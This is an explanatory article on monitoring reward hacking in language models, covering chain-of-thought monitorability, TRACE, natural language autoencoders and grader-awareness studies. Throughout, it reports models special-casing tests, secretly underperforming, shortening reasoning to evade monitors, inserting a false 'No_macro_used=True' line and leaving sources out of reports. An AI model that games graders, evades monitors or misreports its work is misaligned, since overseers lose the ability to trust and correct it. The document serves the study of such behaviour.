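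The monitored model often wrote openly about hacking. One trace contained the words "Let's hack", and the agent then returned whatever error codes the tests expected. The study is good evidence that a monitor can detect a hack the model states openly, but it didn't test whether the monitor wrongly flags honest reasoning about tests. In a separate experiment, making the monitor's verdict part of the reward reduced hacking somewhat but also taught the agent to hack without writing anything the monitor would flag.

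### Where monitoring stands in late 2026

*Monitorability* is how well a monitor can detect a model's misbehavior from what it reads. OpenAI measures it with monitors that read only the reasoning, only the actions, or both. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that chain-of-thought monitorability was substantially lower for GPT-6 Astra than for its earlier models. Astra's reasoning less often contains incriminating information, and reading the actions as well doesn't make up for this. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company as finding "significantly lower full-context monitorability across most output token lengths" than for GPT-5.6 Sol, where "full-context" means the monitor reads everything.

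In one evaluation, just telling Astra about a chain-of-thought monitor could make it shorten its reasoning disproportionately, which occasionally let it evade a monitor that read only the reasoning. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform in secret, it seemed able to do so without alerting monitors built to catch this. OpenAI thinks evasion may be mostly limited to misbehavior that takes little reasoning, because it found no evidence that Astra can hide the reasoning it needs inside ordinary, unrelated text.

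OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that these findings come largely from tests in which the company told the model to evade monitoring. The findings show that a clean trace from Astra is weaker evidence than one from an older model, but they don't show how often Astra conceals anything without being told to.

Astra's control over its own chain of thought increased during reinforcement learning, which OpenAI had not seen in previous models. The cause is unclear. OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not directly grade the chain of thought to any significant degree, but it found that the increase was correlated with a growing ability to do tasks without any written reasoning.

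Lower monitorability also makes it harder to confirm that Astra behaves better. OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol and counted serious misbehavior, such as deleting cloud data without permission. Astra received 34 flags and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. But OpenAI identified misbehavior by judging the chain of thought, so a model whose chain of thought was less incriminating would get fewer flags even if it behaved the same. Evaluations that score actions are more convincing. On the hardest problems in the cybersecurity evaluation with the bait server, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the server in 55.4% of attempts and Astra in none.

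### Why the text leaves the purpose open

A trace can be a complete and truthful record of what the model considered and still not reveal why it acted. Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI say that the reason for o3's misaligned actions can't be read directly from its chain of thought. The reasoning in their transcripts moves back and forth among so many hypotheses that one trace can fit several incompatible explanations of why the model acted.

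In one example, the late o3 checkpoint was instructed not to use code for its intermediate calculations. Its reasoning included a question about whether anyone would know if it did, a note that its code calls would be visible in the conversation, and a decision to obey. The model may have obeyed because of the risk of detection, or it might have obeyed anyway. To find out, researchers would have to rerun the task with the code calls hidden.

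The model's vocabulary makes the text even harder to read. The researchers needed extensive manual review to spot terms such as "scoreboard" that, during training, had come to mean oversight. The model also used "Redwood", probably from the name of Redwood Research, for nearly anything related to AI safety or evaluation. In five alignment evaluations, it wrote "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI". A monitor whose instructions suit an early checkpoint could miss the same kind of reasoning in a late one, so the reasoning may appear to have a new purpose when only its wording has changed.

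Probability gives a way to say how much a trace reveals. Let $T$ be the text, $E$ the hypothesis that the model is exploit-seeking and $Q$ the hypothesis that it is requirement-seeking. Bayes' rule says that

$$\frac{P(E \mid T)}{P(Q \mid T)} = \frac{P(E)}{P(Q)} \times \frac{P(T \mid E)}{P(T \mid Q)}$$

The last ratio measures how much more likely an exploit-seeking model is to write this text than a requirement-seeking one. For "I'll return 2 for that one and the mean for the rest", the ratio is very high. For the trace with `int()`, it is close to 1, so reading the trace barely changes the odds. Even a stronger monitor would need evidence beyond the text, such as what the model does when the test is off.

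### Exploits that models don't write down

Sometimes the trace contains no sign of the exploit. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained three open models on tasks with deliberately flawed rewards. In one task, the prompt set a word limit, but the reward went to answers that exceeded it. In another, the model had to score two answers that people had rated equally good, and the reward favored Gemini's answer over Claude's. In the third, the model had to solve programming problems but earned the reward only for code that passed some of the tests and failed others. For comparison, the researchers trained a copy of each model on a correct reward.

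On average, the models trained on flawed rewards hacked in 87% of their outputs, compared with 5% for the others. The monitor, GPT-5.6 Luna, read the task, its stated intent and the chain of thought, and flagged only 18% of the hacking outputs on average. On the word-limit task, some answers were three times too long even though the reasoning was mainly about staying within the limit. On the programming task, the reasoning in some runs shrank to phrases such as "Output code", which fit none of the four labels.

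Nobody had penalized these models for revealing a hack. Yan and Hewitt's explanation is that a model reasons mainly about what is in its prompt, while training shifts its outputs toward whatever earns reward. Replacing the monitor, GPT-4.1 mini, with the stronger GPT-5.6 Luna helped only when the trace contained something that predicted the hack, such as a draft of the faulty code. It didn't help on the scoring task, where the traces rarely mentioned which company's model had written an answer.

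The researchers also gave the hacking models' reasoning to models that had never learned the hack. On the word-limit task, traces that only listed many topics to cover led these models to exceed the limit about as often as traces that stated the flawed goal did. A trace can therefore help produce an exploit without naming it.

In this experiment, the same exploit worked on every task of a given type, so the models could learn it as a habit. An agent that must find a weakness in unfamiliar tests has more to work out, so it is more likely to reason in writing. Baker and colleagues saw a similar difference. Their monitor caught complex hacks, but such monitors had been less effective against simple ones that fool a reward model with special formatting or trigger phrases.

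*Think Fast* (Gould and Ward, 2026) measures how much models can do without reasoning in text, using more than 30,000 questions. Gould and Ward estimate that GPT-5.5 succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person a little over three minutes, and that this task length has doubled roughly every year for six years. Their median projection is more than 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030, with wide uncertainty. Progress may already be faster. According to OpenAI, results from the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that Astra's task length may be about ten times that of earlier models. Special-casing one list in a `median` function takes a programmer well under a minute, so a current model does not need to reason about it in writing.

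### Cutting the reasoning short

If the words can't be trusted, a monitor can look at how much of the reasoning the model needed. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, start from the idea that exploiting a flaw usually takes less work than doing the task. Their method, TRACE (Truncated Reasoning AUC Evaluation), works as follows:

1. Take a finished chain of thought and cut it off at several points, for example after 25%, 50% and 75% of its length.
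2. At each point, end the reasoning and make the model answer immediately.
3. Score these early answers with the same grader that training uses. On mathematics problems, the researchers sampled five answers at each point and averaged the scores. On programming problems, they took one answer and usually counted the share of tests it passed.
4. Plot the score against the fraction of the reasoning that the model had available, and measure the area under the curve.
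5. Compare this area with the average for the same model before reinforcement learning. A larger area counts as a sign of hacking.

If $t$ is the fraction of the reasoning kept and $R(t)$ is the expected score of an answer given at that point, the TRACE score is

$$\int_0^1 R(t)\,dt$$

Here are two invented traces, both of which end in an answer that passes:

| Reasoning kept | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
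|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that needs its reasoning | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Model that takes a shortcut | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.98 |

The researchers tested TRACE on small models they had trained to exploit planted flaws. In one mathematics setting, the correct answer appeared before the question, disguised as a problem number. In another, the grader accepted any negative number. To identify the real hacks in the first setting, they replaced the disguised answer with a wrong one and checked whether the model failed.

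The resulting traces could look reasonable. One model had to count the irregular triangles formed by the corners of a cube. It got −20, called this clearly incorrect, and after a "re-evaluation" gave 24, the number in the prompt. It could already give that answer early in its reasoning. Where the grader accepted negative numbers, some models solved the problem normally and added a minus sign at the end. TRACE caught this too, because their early answers were consistently negative.

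For comparison, the researchers gave the full traces to text monitors, using a 72-billion-parameter model for mathematics and a 32-billion-parameter model for code. They report that TRACE outperformed these monitors by over 65% in mathematics and over 30% in code. They also tested both methods on a mix of tasks with and without planted answers. In mathematics, TRACE reached an F1 score near the maximum of 1, while the text monitor leveled off near 0.7. In programming, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the text monitor less than 0.1, even though the prompt had asked the model to admit using any solution provided.

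TRACE would misjudge an easy task done honestly. A model can write a correct `median` function in one line:

`return sorted(xs)[(len(xs) - 1) // 2]`

This returns the lower middle value of any even-length list. A capable model could write it after reading the visible test, without further reasoning, so the honest model and the one that special-cases `[1,2,3,4]` would both score close to 1. If most of the training tasks are hard, the comparison value will be low, and TRACE will flag both. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the method is meant for tasks that need extended reasoning and fails when a model can solve a task at once or guess the answer from the context, as with multiple-choice questions.

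An honest model's score could also rise during training because the model gets better at the tasks. In the experiments, the scores of honestly trained models stayed flat or fell, but these were small models working mainly on difficult mathematics.

For the `median` task, scoring the early answers on a second set of tests as well would help. The one-line function passes tests on other even-length lists as early as it passes the visible one, while the special-cased function never passes them. But this requires good hidden tests, and a developer who has them can catch the special case without TRACE.

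TRACE can also miss an exploit that takes a lot of work. In the training run that Baker and colleagues monitored, one agent found a compiled copy of the reference solution, converted it back into readable code and copied it. An agent like that can't pass until it has done most of the work, so its early answers would fail like an honest agent's. Text monitors do better on such exploits. When Wang and colleagues replaced a planted answer such as 12 with "3x3+3", the model had to work out the hint in its reasoning, and the largest text monitor could catch it doing so. The same monitor failed on hints that gave the answer directly. Using both methods would catch more exploits but would not clear the honest `median` function that TRACE flags by mistake.

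### When exploit-seeking is rare

Even an accurate monitor gives mostly false alarms if what it looks for is rare. Suppose 1% of traces are exploit-seeking, and a monitor flags 95% of those and 5% of the rest. Out of 10,000 traces, 100 are exploit-seeking and the monitor flags 95 of them. It also flags 495 of the other 9,900. Only 95 of its 590 flags are right, or about 16%. In general, if $p$ is the share of exploit-seeking traces, $s$ the monitor's sensitivity (another name for recall) and $f$ its false-alarm rate, the share of correct flags is

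$$\frac{s\,p}{s\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

The result depends heavily on both $p$ and $f$. With sensitivity still at 95%, the share of correct flags is:

| Exploit-seeking traces | 5% false alarms | 1% false alarms | 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 68% | 91% | 99% |
| 1% | 16% | 49% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 9% | 49% |

Baker and colleagues measured a precision of 77% in a run where two hacks were widespread. That figure therefore wouldn't apply to a run like o3's, where successful hacking was very rare.

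A second monitor helps if its mistakes are unrelated to the first's. With the same error rates, it would confirm about 90 of the 95 correct flags and 25 of the 495 false ones, so 78% of the confirmed flags would be right. But two monitors that read the same ambiguous sentence will tend to make the same mistake. Running the code on new inputs, or running the task again with the checker off, gives evidence that doesn't depend on the wording.

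Researchers who know the monitor's error rates can estimate how common exploit-seeking is, even if some flags are wrong, by subtracting the expected false alarms. In the example, the monitor flags 5.9% of all traces, and the corrected estimate is $(0.059 - 0.05)/(0.95 - 0.05)$, or 1%. This estimate is sensitive to small errors in the assumed false-alarm rate. If the researchers assume 5% and the rate is really 6%, they will get an estimate of 2.1% instead of 1%. If it is really 4%, their estimate will fall slightly below zero. A model that starts to use new words for its grader could easily shift the false-alarm rate by that much.

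Errors matter more if developers use the monitor to decide which traces to train on. Discarding all 590 flagged traces removes nearly all the exploit-seeking ones and only 5% of the rest. But the false alarms won't be spread evenly, because a monitor is unlikely to flag a trace that never mentions tests. Suppose that 1,000 of the 9,900 traces that aren't exploit-seeking use the tests to work out what the user wants, and that all the false alarms fall on them. The filter then discards almost half of the requirement-seeking traces, which the developers wanted to keep.

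## Telling the two apart in a model's internal activations

A model that exploits its grader without writing about it may still show signs of this in its internal activations. For every token the model reads or writes, each layer computes a long list of numbers, the *activation*, which later layers use to choose what comes next. Anthropic (2026) looked for reasoning about graders in these activations and reported the results in the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model with different safeguards. The card separates nominal from exploitative grader awareness and compares how common each is in coding tasks used for training.

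The model almost never wrote this awareness down, so a monitor that read only its chain of thought would have missed nearly all of it. Anthropic analyzed a different version of the model from the one it released, and warns that results for the released model could differ significantly.

### Turning activations into text

The main tool was a *natural language autoencoder*, or NLA, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe in detail. It consists of two language models. The *verbalizer* receives one activation and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The *reconstructor* sees only this description and tries to work out the original activation. Training rewards descriptions that lead to a close reconstruction. If $h$ is the activation, $\hat h$ the reconstruction and $\bar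 h$ the average activation, the fraction of variance explained is

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\hat h\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\bar h\|^2}$$

A value of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is a perfect reconstruction.

Both networks start as copies of the model under study. Without further training, the copies produced nonsense, because a language model has never taken an activation as input. So the researchers first trained them on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written of the text leading up to each activation. This brought the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4, and reinforcement learning then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

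The reward depends only on the reconstruction, so the two networks could in principle have developed a private code. To check, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

An example in the paper comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. The model had to complete a task without using macros (named pieces of code that expand into longer ones). It used a macro anyway and put the line `No_macro_used=True` at the top of the script. According to the NLA's descriptions, the model was reasoning about a presumed grader and treated this line as a way to mislead the grader. None of that reasoning appeared in its written output.

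### Checking the descriptions against known cases

NLA descriptions contain many false claims. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were right more often than specific details, and that claims were more reliable if they recurred at several tokens. But they could check only claims about the text the model was reading, because nobody can look up what the model was thinking.

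Models with planted motives provide a better test. Other researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit its reward model. They trained it on text about an invented paper listing 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. The model learned to act on 47 of them while hiding this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked an auditing agent to find the cause of this behavior. With an NLA, the agent could succeed without seeing any of the model's training data. In a typical successful run, it got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then read the NLA's descriptions, which linked this to known reward-model biases.

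This is good evidence that an NLA can detect a kind of exploit-seeking that the model conceals, but the result depended on the layer. The successful NLA read a layer just before the middle of the network. NLAs that read a layer two-thirds of the way through often mentioned individual biases but not the reward model, which was the reason for them.

The researchers also tested whether a description captures something that affects the model's choice. They used a version of the toy environment from the o3 studies, in which the user asks for an odd number and a formula in the prompt rewards even ones. Claude Opus 4.6 almost always returned an even number and never mentioned the reward. According to the descriptions, the model knew even numbers were rewarded, suspected an alignment test and was considering both answers.

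The researchers edited the description so that even numbers were penalized instead of rewarded. They ran the original text $z$ and the edited text $z'$ through the reconstructor $A$, and added the difference to the model's own activation at one token of the prompt:

$$h \;\rightarrow\; h + \alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}, \qquad \Delta = A(z') - A(z)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. Odd answers were more common than with a random vector, and the model still always answered with a number. Nothing in the edit referred to odd numbers, so it probably changed what the model believed about the reward instead of just making odd numbers more likely. However, the underlying behavior changed with small details of the prompt, and the team couldn't reproduce it through the model's public interface.

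### How Anthropic labeled an episode

For the grader-awareness study, Anthropic labeled training episodes in four steps:

1. Choose 50 random tokens from the text the model wrote.
2. Run the NLA on the activation at each token.
3. Check each description for grader awareness.
4. Give a Claude model a summary of the environment and the transcript, along with any flagged descriptions and the text around those tokens. This judge decides whether the episode shows unwritten grader awareness, and whether it is nominal or exploitative.

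A sample of 50 tokens can easily miss a short thought. If a share $f$ of the tokens would produce a description that mentions the grader, the chance of sampling at least one of them is about $1-(1-f)^{50}$:

| Tokens with grader awareness | Chance of sampling at least one |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% |
| 0.5% | 22% |
| 1% | 39% |
| 5% | 92% |

Suppose that in every episode, a model represents the existence of a grader (nominal awareness) at 5% of its tokens and a plan to exploit it (exploitative awareness) at 0.5%. A random sample of 50 tokens per episode would include nominal awareness in about 92% of episodes but exploitative awareness in only about 22%. Exploitative awareness can therefore seem rare because the plans occupy few tokens, even if they occur in every episode.

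False claims have the opposite effect. If the verbalizer wrongly mentions a grader at one token in a thousand, about 5% of episodes will contain a false mention that the judge has to weigh.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had used a similar procedure to measure *evaluation awareness*, a model's belief that it is being tested. It flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from ordinary internal coding work, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The measured rate exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those Opus 4.6 wrote nothing about being tested. On one evaluation, however, Opus 4.6 wrote about its suspicion more often than the NLA detected it. The written remarks were a small part of a long response, and the NLA found no sign of awareness even at the tokens next to them. The researchers therefore recommend using the measure to compare conditions, not to estimate how often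 a model believes something.

### What the two labels cover

Anthropic labels awareness exploitative if the NLA indicates that the model is explicitly considering how the grader will interpret its actions. This covers more than planning an exploit. Here is how some invented descriptions from the `median` task might be labeled:

| Description of the activation | Likely label | Kind of reasoning |
|---|---|---|
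| A grader will run tests on this function | Nominal | Could be either |
| Hidden tests will probably expect the lower middle value for every even-length list | Unclear | Requirement-seeking |
| The judge will take a note about edge cases as a sign of careful work | Exploitative | Depends on whether the user wants the note |
| A special case for one list will get past the tests | Exploitative | Exploit-seeking |

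A model that notes the existence of a grader may then infer the user's convention, write a special case or ignore the grader, so nominal awareness is not the same as requirement-seeking. The second description could get either label because the model is thinking about how tests will treat its code, but does so to find the rule. Anthropic designed the labels to find exploitation. A study of requirement-seeking would need a third label for reasoning that uses the grader as evidence about the task.

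A case from Mythos 5's training shows how hard such a label would be to apply. The model was working as a coding agent in a repository whose version history contained the reference solution, and the task did not forbid looking at it. It recognized that the task was graded and followed the reference, justifying this in its reasoning partly by saying that the reference used "a reasonably concise name". Its report to the user mentioned neither the reference nor the version history. At the token where the model justified the choice, the NLA described reasoning that had to look like good engineering practice and "not just 'matching the grader'".

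Matching a name that hidden tests may call is often the only way to meet an unstated requirement. The stronger evidence of exploit-seeking is that the model apparently saw its own justification as a cover and left the source out of its report. Anthropic cautions that an NLA description alone shows only that the model associates its situation with a concept, not that it is reasoning about the concept or acting on it.

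### Where grader awareness occurs

Anthropic defines *grader hacking* as exploiting a model-based grader to get a higher reward. It sorted its coding environments by the risk of grader hacking, using factors such as the kinds of prompts and the objectives in each environment. Most of the awareness was nominal. Both nominal and exploitative awareness were considerably more common in the high-risk environments, and exploitative awareness occurred almost exclusively there.

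The high-risk environments reward the model partly for behavior that another model judges. The results are therefore better evidence about catering to a judge's preferences than about special-casing unit tests. They fit the argument that models learn to think about a grader when doing so increases their reward, since a judge's opinion of a report is harder to predict from the task than the test result for a correct sorting function.

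The labeling procedure could also have exaggerated the contrast. The judge read a summary of each environment, so it may have been more likely to label awareness exploitative when the summary described a model grading style. Claude models were also involved at nearly every step. The verbalizer began as a copy of the model under study and learned its style from summaries that Opus 4.5 wrote when prompted to focus on what a language model must be "thinking about". Another Claude model made the final decision. These models may all share the same assumptions about what a graded coding task looks like.

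In the evaluation-awareness study, two researchers labeled 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the automatic judge on 97% of them. This shows that the judge labels descriptions much as people do, but not that the descriptions are true. The system card doesn't describe a similar check for the distinction between nominal and exploitative awareness.

To corroborate the NLA results, Anthropic used *probes*, which are simpler and can't invent a story. The researchers gave the model the prompt "The Assistant is writing code:" and variants stating, for example, that the Assistant was in a training episode and would be graded on its style by a language model. Subtracting the activation for the plain prompt from that for a variant gives a vector $v$ that points toward grader awareness. For each of the 50 sampled tokens, they measured how closely the activation $h_t$ aligned with it:

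$$\frac{(h_t-\bar h)\cdot v}{\|h_t-\bar h\|\,\|v\|}$$

The result ranges from −1 to 1, and a higher value means closer alignment. Values were broadly higher in the high-risk environments. Within those, they were higher in episodes that the NLA procedure had labeled grader-aware.

This supports the claim that the model represents being graded. It is weaker evidence for the distinction between nominal and exploitative awareness, because the comparison was between aware and unaware episodes. Also, when Anthropic measured evaluation awareness in Mythos 5 with an NLA, with probes and by asking the model directly, the correlations between the three were positive but small. The methods may capture different aspects of awareness, or some may be noisy.

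Anthropic also tried to measure grader awareness with *sparse autoencoders*, but couldn't. A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation down into a weighted combination of vectors from a learned dictionary. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) explains that these vectors are labeled afterwards, by inspection, whereas an NLA uses ordinary English from the start. Anthropic suspects that the dictionaries lacked the right vectors or that its way of labeling them was inadequate, since the idea of being graded combines several simpler ones.

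### Growth during training

Anthropic applied the measures to checkpoints from different points in training. In the high-risk environments, nominal and exploitative awareness both increased, and nominal awareness increased more. A separate monitor read only the chain of thought and looked for references to guidelines or instructions that weren't in the task, which could be a sign that the model was imagining a grader's criteria. This monitor also flagged more episodes as training went on, but far fewer than the NLA did.

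The NLA trend could be misleading if the NLA becomes less accurate as training changes the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that NLAs transfer well between finetuned versions of the same model, though they didn't study this carefully. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that an NLA generally worked on lightly finetuned models without retraining, but its reconstructions were noticeably worse for the largest model. A long reinforcement learning run could change a model more than light finetuning does. The monitor doesn't use activations, so its results make it less likely that this problem explains the whole increase.

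Training an NLA for longer won't necessarily make it better at this work. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested NLAs on tasks such as detecting that a hint had misled a model or that a model had made something up without saying so. Performance on every test improved early in training, but on some tests it could get worse later. They also extended the method to use several layers and tokens at once and to make fewer false claims, which would address two of the weaknesses in the grader-awareness study.

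### Suppressing grader awareness

So far, the evidence shows that grader awareness is associated with certain environments, but not that it changes what the model does. Anthropic tested for an effect using *activation steering*, which means adding a vector to a model's activations as it works, or subtracting one, to strengthen or weaken whatever the vector represents. Højmark and colleagues instead used finetuning to change what a model believed about its grader.

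The researchers built three vectors by comparing the plain coding prompt with prompts that described a different situation:

- The Assistant is in a training environment and will be graded.
- The Assistant is exploiting its LLM judge.
- The Assistant is using a style that explicitly exploits an LLM judge.

Subtracting such a vector $v$ from the activation $h$ at every layer gives $h' = h - \alpha v$. The strength $\alpha$ has to be small, because too much steering makes the output incoherent. Anthropic used the same method in an experiment on evaluation awareness, with a strength of 0.01 on a scale where 1 is the average size of an activation in the middle layer. The control was a vector with no relevant meaning, made from one sentence about a train arriving and another about a train leaving.

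Researchers ran the steered model on a random selection of high-risk environments and counted three habits in what it wrote to the user: flagging minor decisions as judgment calls, making a show of its good conduct, and explicitly stating that it had followed the user's instructions. Suppressing grader awareness made these habits less common and lowered the part of the reward that depends on judged behavior. The vector aimed most specifically at exploiting a judge lowered that part of the reward the most.

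Steering mainly affected how the model presented its work and left the content and overall approach of its solutions much the same. The researchers didn't quantify this, so they can't rule out a small change in coding ability. They also saw no egregious increase in misaligned tendencies.

The drop in reward suggests that the judges had been rewarding these habits. In the first version of the two-decision model, exploit-seeking grew even though no exploit ever succeeded. Here, by contrast, at least some of the reasoning about the grader apparently earned reward, so the increase in exploitative awareness may be more than a side effect.

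It is less clear whether the habits are exploits. If a user's request doesn't cover even-length lists, the user needs to know that returning the lower middle value was a judgment call, but a similar note about a temporary variable's name is clutter. Anthropic describes the habits as superficial and not obviously desirable, but the experiment counted them without separating useful notes from useless ones.

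The vectors may also represent more than grader awareness. One prompt mentions style, and the researchers then measured style, so that vector might reduce the model's attention to style regardless of who is reading. Anthropic found a similar problem with one of its evaluation-awareness vectors, which may also affect how conversational and friendly the model is. In the evaluation-awareness experiment, some control vectors changed misaligned behavior about as much as the most effective relevant vector. Steering of any kind can evidently disturb a model, so the results for the three habits are more convincing if several different vectors reduce those habits.

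Researchers could use the same method to look for requirement-seeking. Of the two `median` models, one used the lower-middle rule and the other had a special case for the visible list. If suppressing grader awareness made both return the textbook mean, both would fail the visible test, but only the first would do worse on the hidden test, because the second had already failed it. A drop in the hidden test score would therefore suggest that the model had been using its awareness of the grader to learn the task.

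If suppressing a model's awareness of the grader left its score unchanged, the result would be harder to interpret. A model can treat a visible test as an ordinary example of what the user wants, without representing it as part of a grader. It would then still try to work out the user's requirements with grader awareness suppressed, as a developer would want.

Anthropic did not run the reverse experiment, which would strengthen grader awareness and check whether hacking increased. It notes that this experiment would directly test whether grader awareness makes a model more inclined to exploit the success criteria against the spirit of a task.

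### Real use and more realistic prompts

Anthropic found little grader awareness in transcripts of coding work inside the company, so something in the training environments seems to trigger it. But training tasks differ from real work in many ways, so the researchers also edited some training prompts to look more like real use by rewriting the user's message and adding parts of the software in which the deployed model runs.

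The edits made the three habits less common and lowered the training reward, but NLA-measured grader awareness fell only modestly. If awareness were the only cause of the habits, a modest drop in awareness would be unlikely to reduce them significantly. Anthropic concludes that other features of the training prompts also produce the habits. For instance, a model could learn to declare its compliance whenever a prompt lists formal requirements, without thinking about a judge.

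The experiment doesn't identify those features, because it changed the user's message and the surrounding software at the same time. It also doesn't establish whether the remaining awareness is accurate. The edited tasks were still training tasks with a real grader, so a model that still represented a grader was correct.

Anthropic doesn't consider these results a cause for concern about the model's alignment. But it thinks excessive grader awareness could affect how behavior carries over from training to real use, and that developers should monitor it.

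### How the measure changed between system cards

Anthropic's 2026 system cards don't provide a single series of measurements. The macro example from Mythos Preview in April shows unwritten reasoning about a grader in one training transcript. In June, Anthropic described reasoning about being graded as significant in both Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5, and introduced more detailed measurements for Mythos 5, including the split between nominal and exploitative awareness.

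Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 highlights a different measure, *verbalized* grader awareness, which counts cases where the model writes that it is being graded. Such cases were more common in agentic coding environments than in alignment environments. On matched coding tasks, they were about as common in Mythos 5.1 as in Opus 5.

| Model | What Anthropic looked for | Where it looked |
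|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Reasoning about misleading a grader, in one example | Activations |
| A version of Mythos 5 | Unwritten awareness, nominal or exploitative | Activations, with a chain-of-thought monitor for comparison |
| Mythos 5.1, compared with Opus 5 | Written statements that the model is being graded | Text |

The rate at which Mythos 5.1 mentions grading in writing can't be compared with the NLA results for Mythos 5. A model could write "tests will check this" more often while planning fewer exploits, or the reverse. In the June study, nearly all grader awareness was unwritten, so a count of written statements may miss most of it.

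Mythos 5.1 successfully cheated in its training environments at or near the lowest rate of any recent model, according to Anthropic. As in the o3 run, a model can evidently write about being graded without often exploiting the grader. But Mythos 5.1 controls the content of its reasoning more reliably than earlier Claude models except Mythos Preview, and Anthropic takes this as weak evidence that its chain of thought may become harder to monitor. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 could therefore write about grading at similar rates but differ in what they leave unwritten.

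## What each kind of reasoning generalizes to after training

*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner, 2025) reports a small coding experiment in which a model trained only on honest solutions hacked more often afterwards. This is surprising because one would expect a model to learn honest work if its developer caught every exploit and trained it only on honest work, whatever it had considered along the way.

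### Honest answers, more hacking

The tasks resembled the version of `median` in which the test contradicts the specification. GPT-4o-mini received a coding problem with its tests, one of which was wrong, so its code could pass them all only by special-casing that test's input. The researchers built the training data in three steps:

1. They sampled answers under a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message) that told the model to pass the tests, with special cases if necessary, or get no reward. Under this prompt, 28% of its answers were hacks.
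2. They removed the hacks. They sampled ten answers to each problem to find an honest one, then had a judge model filter out any hacks that remained. Checking by hand, they found and removed two or three special cases that the judge had missed. This left 146 examples.
3. They deleted the system prompt, so that each chain of thought and answer now followed the plain problem. They call this *recontextualization*.

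They then used *supervised finetuning*, which trains a model to imitate given text without using rewards. They trained a control model on honest answers with the original system prompt kept. On new problems of the same kind, the control hacked less than GPT-4o-mini had before training, while the recontextualized model hacked significantly more.

The researchers also trained models only on hacks. Recontextualized training on honest answers produced nearly as much hacking as ordinary training on hacks. One commenter found this comparison misleading because the ordinary training kept the prompt that asked for hacks, so the model may mainly have learned to follow that prompt. Recontextualized training on hacks produced the most hacking of all, so it still mattered whether the answers were honest.

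The reasoning that came with the honest answers may explain this. According to a judge model, 50% of the traces mentioned a test case, 32% stated an intention to pass the tests, and 20% noted that one of the tests was wrong. The labeling scheme for `median` traces would class the first two as "mention" and "aim", which fit either kind of reasoning. Some traces also considered a bypass, though nobody counted how many. In one, GPT-4o-mini considered adding "a simple conditional structure to work around the incorrect expectations" and then wrote the correct function. In another, the model looked for a rule to explain a test in which the maximum of three numbers wasn't the largest, and it also wrote correct code. Of ten traces picked at random, the researchers considered seven innocent, one borderline and two suspicious.

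Honest examples can increase hacking if they make a model think about passing tests more than they discourage it from cheating. In the two-decision model, the share of attempts with an exploit is $g \cdot e$, where $g$ is how often the model thinks about the grader and $e$ is how often that leads to an exploit. Here are two invented cases in which training on honest answers halves $e$:

| Model | $g$ before and after | $e$ before and after | Exploits before and after |
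|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely thinks about tests | 10% → 50% | 30% → 15% | 3% → 7.5% |
| Nearly always does | 90% → 90% | 60% → 30% | 54% → 27% |

Results on other models fit this pattern. The researchers trained three more OpenAI models on the examples from GPT-4o-mini. Hacking increased in GPT-4o but decreased in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked a lot to begin with. One commenter offered much the same explanation, saying that models have firmer habits about what they answer than about how they reason, so this training mostly changes the reasoning, and the answers follow.

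### Reinforced reasoning or a hidden trait

The rival explanation is *subliminal learning*, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated output. The honest answers came from a model that had been told to hack, so their wording or code might contain a statistical trace of that instruction, whatever the reasoning was about.

GPT-4o-mini wrote the training data, and subliminal learning should mostly fail in models with a different origin. Yet in every other model tested, recontextualized training led to more hacking than ordinary training on the same answers. Azarbal and colleagues conclude that the effect isn't purely subliminal. It was strongest in GPT-4o-mini, so a subliminal effect may have added to it there.

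The answers in the control with the original system prompt were just as honest, so honest answers don't increase hacking by themselves. But this control doesn't distinguish between the two explanations, because deleting the prompt could have strengthened either test-focused reasoning or a hidden trait.

Training on the answers alone, without the chains of thought, would better separate the effect of the reasoning from the effect of the code. If hacking still increased, something in the code would have to be the cause. Several commenters asked for this experiment, and one expected the increase to mostly disappear. Another proposed training on honest answers whose reasoning didn't mention tests. In reply, one of the researchers predicted that halving the mentions of tests would shrink the effect by 40% in GPT-4o-mini and by 70% in the other models. The researcher was in effect guessing that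 the subliminal part of the effect is substantial only in GPT-4o-mini.

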